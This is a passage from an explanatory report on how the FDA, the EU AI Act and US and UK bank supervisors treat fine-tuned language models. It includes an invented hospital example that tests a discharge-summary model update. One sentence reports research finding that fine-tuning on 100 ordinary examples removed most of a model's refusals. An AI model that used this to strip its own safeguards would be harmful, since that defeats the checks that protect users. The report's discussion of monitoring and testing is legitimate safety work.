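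Suppose an authorised plan lets a manufacturer retrain a model on each new year of hospital records, provided the model omits important facts no more than 2 percentage points more often than before. A retrained model that meets this limit can go on sale without a new submission. The manufacturer needs a new submission to add treatment recommendations, because that is a new use. It generally also needs one to relax the limit after a model fails to meet it, because that changes the plan. Small changes that never required a submission don't belong in the plan, and the manufacturer documents them in its quality system.

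A plan to "fine-tune as needed" would be too vague. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that in the December 2024 version the FDA recommended a limited number of specific modifications. This recommendation is harder to follow for a language model than for a program that measures tumours, because fine-tuning a language model for one task can change its behaviour on others.

### Language models outside the device rules

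Many language-model products used in hospitals are not devices. US law exempts software for administrative work such as billing, and it exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA updated its guidance on the second group in January 2026. To qualify, decision-support software has to meet four conditions, which two law firms, Hooper Lundy and Cooley, in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), set out between them:

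- it does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic devices
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports a healthcare professional, not a patient
- the professional can review the basis for its recommendations independently and need not rely mainly on them

Software that summarises patient data for a doctor may fall outside the FDA's medical device rules, while software for time-critical decisions remains a device, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. It also notes the FDA's warning about automation bias, clinicians' tendency to rely too much on software. The FDA could regulate some products between these two groups but chooses not to. One example in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis,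 as long as a clinician stays involved and the tool does not analyse the image itself.

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A change plan for a generative language model would therefore have no precedent, though hospitals use many such models outside the device rules.

The FDA has begun to consider how it would regulate generative AI-enabled medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which is neither a rule nor draft guidance, and took comments until October 19. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper rates risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the harm a wrong output could cause. The FDA's paper does not settle which generative products count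 as devices.

The paper suggests testing such a device on standard benchmarks and then under more realistic conditions, such as shadow deployment, in which the model runs on real patients' data but clinicians don't see or use its output. The FDA also concedes, in a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for testing on a representative sample to be practical. It asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterward. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is doubtful, because in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make that trade. She also points out that the paper does not explain how a manufacturer should derive acceptance criteria for software whose outputs vary, which anyone writing a change plan would need to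 know first.

A manufacturer that builds on another company's model may have little information about that model, yet it remains responsible for the finished device. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusals, output formatting and version control among the things the outside model may determine. The FDA asked what contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers notice when a supplier changes the model. It also proposed letting model developers file confidential information with the agency, which manufacturers could then cite with permission.

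### Modified models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both finished systems, such as a credit-scoring product, and the general-purpose models inside them. Fine-tuning can create obligations at either level.

The Act's strictest rules for finished systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change, made after a system is on the market, that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The conformity assessment is the check that the system meets those requirements. A provider can therefore fine-tune a system without substantially modifying it by describing future updates in the original assessment, much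 as it would in an FDA change plan, and staying within that description.

Drift matters here because the compliance requirements include accuracy and robustness. An unplanned update that makes a credit-scoring system less accurate for some applicants could well be a substantial modification, even if nobody intended that effect. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A bank that substantially modifies a system it bought becomes its provider under Article 25, with all the provider's obligations. So does a company that adapts a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk use.

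The modifier also becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses enough computation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model, or fixed figures if the modifier cannot determine or estimate that amount. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one 50,000th of the threshold. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification.

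This threshold has little to do with drift, and almost no ordinary fine-tuning will come near it. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 everyday examples removed most refusals and took very little computation. The rules on substantial modification are therefore much more likely to matter to someone who fine-tunes a deployed model.

Many of the Act's dates moved in July 2026, when the EU published an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives July 27 as the day it took effect. The new dates for high-risk systems below come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the date for marking content from the Slovenian regulator's page, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*:

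| Date | Obligations that start to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk AI built into regulated products |

A high-risk system that is already on sale when the Act's new obligations start to apply to its category generally does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. A fine-tuning run in 2028 could therefore bring an old credit-scoring product under the Act for the first time.

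### Bank supervision in the United States

US banks worked from a 2011 document called SR 11-7 until April 17, 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

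SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. They need enough expertise, independence and authority to get problems fixed. Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need can use the model earlier, but it should limit that use or monitor the model more closely.

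The guidance has no separate procedure for updates. How often a bank revalidates a model depends partly on how often and how much it changes the model. The bank may need to adjust or redevelop a model whose results stay outside the bank's own performance thresholds, and it needs to do further analysis if it puts the model to a new use. Banks that customise a supplier's model, a description that roughly fits fine-tuning, should document, justify and evaluate their changes.

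Yet a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. SR 26-2 therefore applies if a bank fine-tunes a base model to output the probability that a borrower will default, but not if it fine-tunes the same base model to write loan recommendations, as in the credit-risk assistant described in the previous section. Sullivan & Cromwell note that general risk-management expectations still cover such tools, and fair-lending law applies to the decisions whatever software the bank uses.

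One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since partly filled the gap. On November 4, 2026, it issued *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners whose title is an executive order's term for AI. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and it ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. For example, the OCC notes that a simple rule-based program with authority to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

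According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework suggests that a bank reassess a use when making a material change, and that it monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Monitoring rare events would help catch drift that averages hide. But the framework sets no enforceable standards and phrases its suggestions as things a bank "may" do.

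More guidance may follow. When bank regulators replaced the old guidance, they announced that they would ask banks for information about generative AI, according to an OCC bulletin. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that regulators were increasing their efforts to contain the risks of AI.

### Bank supervision in the United Kingdom

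In *SS1/23* (2023), the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out five principles it expects firms to follow in managing their models. They apply to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles cover how a firm identifies and classifies its models, governs them, develops and uses them, validates them independently, and limits the damage when they go wrong. Since April 2026, the PRA has also expected these firms to assess their stress-test models against *SS1/23*, as set out in *LIAF01/26* (2026).

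The UK statement has no exclusion like the American one. The 2023 text's definition of a model covers qualitative outputs, whereas SR 26-2 refers to quantitative estimates. A language model that writes credit assessments can therefore fall within the UK principles. A regulator's text reposted by regalert.today describes the principles as independent of technology but deliberately including factors relevant to AI. The PRA has updated SS1/23 since 2023, and firms should use the version on the Bank of England's website because the copy in the PRA's rulebook entry was out of date in August 2026.

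The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, has made no new rules for AI. Addleshaw Goddard report that the regulator applies its existing rules, including the duty to deliver good outcomes for consumers, and that it had indicated it would publish guidance on good and bad practice at the end of 2026.

### No KL limit

SR 26-2 sets no numerical limit on KL divergence or any other measure of drift, and none of the other rules appears to set one either. Regulators let the company choose the limits and focus on whether it chose them sensibly, wrote them down beforehand and acted on the results. The FDA reviews the acceptance criteria a manufacturer proposes, the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and US bank supervisors look at the thresholds a bank sets for itself.

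Regulators also use the word "drift" differently. When the FDA asked for comments on "performance drift" in 2025, it meant a decline over time in how well a device works, for instance because clinical practice has changed, as 24x7's *FDA Seeks Public Comment* explains.

A company can still use KL internally, and a device maker could even make it an acceptance criterion in a change plan. But once the FDA had authorised the plan, an update that exceeded the KL limit would fall outside it, even if the only change was a new house style. KL is more useful as an alarm that prompts people to examine the update more closely.

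### An invented example: updating a discharge-summary model

A hospital uses a fine-tuned language model to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. A hospital doctor edits and signs each one. The hospital wants a new, shorter layout, so it trains the model with LoRA on 4,000 recent summaries. This example and its figures are invented.

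The model only summarises existing notes for a doctor to check, so the hospital's lawyers conclude that it is probably not a medical device. The hospital follows the three parts of an FDA change plan anyway, because it then has to decide what counts as failure before anyone has seen a result.

The hospital first freezes version 3 of the model, the one in use, as the reference. It saves the weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and the software that fetches patient notes. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists prompts, retrieval and guardrails among the things that can change a generative device. The hospital also keeps version 1 and repeats the clinical tests against it, to catch small losses that add up over several updates.

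The test cases come from admissions after those in the training data, and some come from a second site that supplied no training data. Pharmacists and doctors mark the summaries without knowing which version produced them. The hospital limits only increases in clinical errors, since it would welcome a decrease, but it uses an equivalence margin of 5 points in either direction for refusals.

The KL alarm is harder to set, because there is no table for converting nats into clinical harm. The last two updates that doctors accepted had average reverse KLs of 4.8 and 6.5 nats per summary. The hospital therefore sets the alarm at an average of 8 nats, with a second alarm if more than 5% of summaries exceed 20 nats. Both levels are too high for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee anything about behaviour. If either alarm goes off, someone has to read the summaries with the highest KL before the tests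 continue.

The candidate, version 4, follows the new layout in 97% of summaries. The other results are:

| Test | Cases | Version 3 | Version 4 | 90% interval for the change | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reverse KL | 1,000 | | 5.9 nats | | 8 nats | Pass |
| Summaries above 20 nats | 1,000 | | 2.1% | | 5% | Pass |
| Statement not supported by the notes | 800 | 3.0% | 2.8% | −1.2 to +0.7 points | +2 points | Pass |
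| Refuses to falsify a record | 400 | 92% | 91% | −2.8 to +0.8 points | ±5 points | Pass |
| Refuses a legitimate request | 400 | 4% | 5% | −0.5 to +2.5 points | ±5 points | Pass |
| Omits a medicine that doctors stopped | 800 | 2.0% | 5.5% | +2.2 to +4.8 points | +2 points | Fail |

Version 4 passes the KL test but fails the last clinical test. The new layout has a heading for current medicines, and many of the training summaries listed only what the patient should take at home, so the model learned to leave out medicines that doctors had stopped. A patient who still has a blood thinner at home might keep taking it because nobody told the family doctor that the hospital had stopped it.

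KL could hardly have caught this. If the chance of an omission rises from 2% to 5.5% in every case, it can add as little as

0.055 ln(0.055/0.02) + 0.945 ln(0.945/0.98) = 0.02 nats

to the average. If the extra omissions are instead concentrated in 3.5% of cases, where version 4 always leaves the medicine out, each of those cases adds 3.9 nats and the average rises by 0.14. Most of the 5.9 nats comes from the new layout, which is the change the hospital wanted. Lowering the alarm to 5 nats would have stopped this update, but it would also have stopped one of the two earlier updates that doctors were happy with.

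A doctor, a pharmacist and an engineer who did not train the model decide whether to approve an update. They have agreed that an update must pass every test, so they reject version 4, although most of its results are good. If the model were a device with a similar authorised plan, the manufacturer could not release version 4 under that plan either.

The hospital adds a line for stopped medicines to the layout, corrects the training summaries and trains version 5, starting again from version 3. It repeats all the tests, using 800 new cases for the one that failed because the first 800 have now influenced the training. On the new cases, version 3 omits a stopped medicine 2.1% of the time, compared with 1.9% for version 5. The interval for the change runs from −1.1 to +0.6 percentage points, and version 5 passes all the tests.

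Version 5 then runs in shadow for two weeks, drafting summaries that doctors don't see. After that the hospital uses it on one ward for a month before extending it to the other wards. Version 3 stays loaded with its own prompt and settings, and the pharmacist on duty can switch back to it without asking the engineers. Switching back doesn't recall summaries that have already gone out, so the hospital records which version wrote each one, and staff can find the affected patients and correct their records if version 5 has to be withdrawn.

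After release, a pharmacist checks 100 summaries a week for patients whose doctors stopped a medicine. The pharmacist checks the drafts as well as the signed versions, since doctors' corrections would otherwise hide a rise in errors. Six or more omissions in a week trigger a review. If the true omission rate is still 2%, this happens by chance in about 1.6% of weeks, or roughly once in 15 months. If the rate has risen to 5.5%, the check has a 47% chance of catching the rise in a given week and a 92% chance of catching it within four weeks.

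The hospital also runs a fixed set of old cases through the live system every night and computes the KL from the results saved at release. The weights have not changed, so the KL should be almost exactly zero. Anything higher means that somebody has altered the prompt, the software or the model without approval, and KL is very sensitive to such changes. The test can't detect a change in the patients, because the cases are always the same, so the pharmacist's weekly check has to continue for as long as the model is in use.
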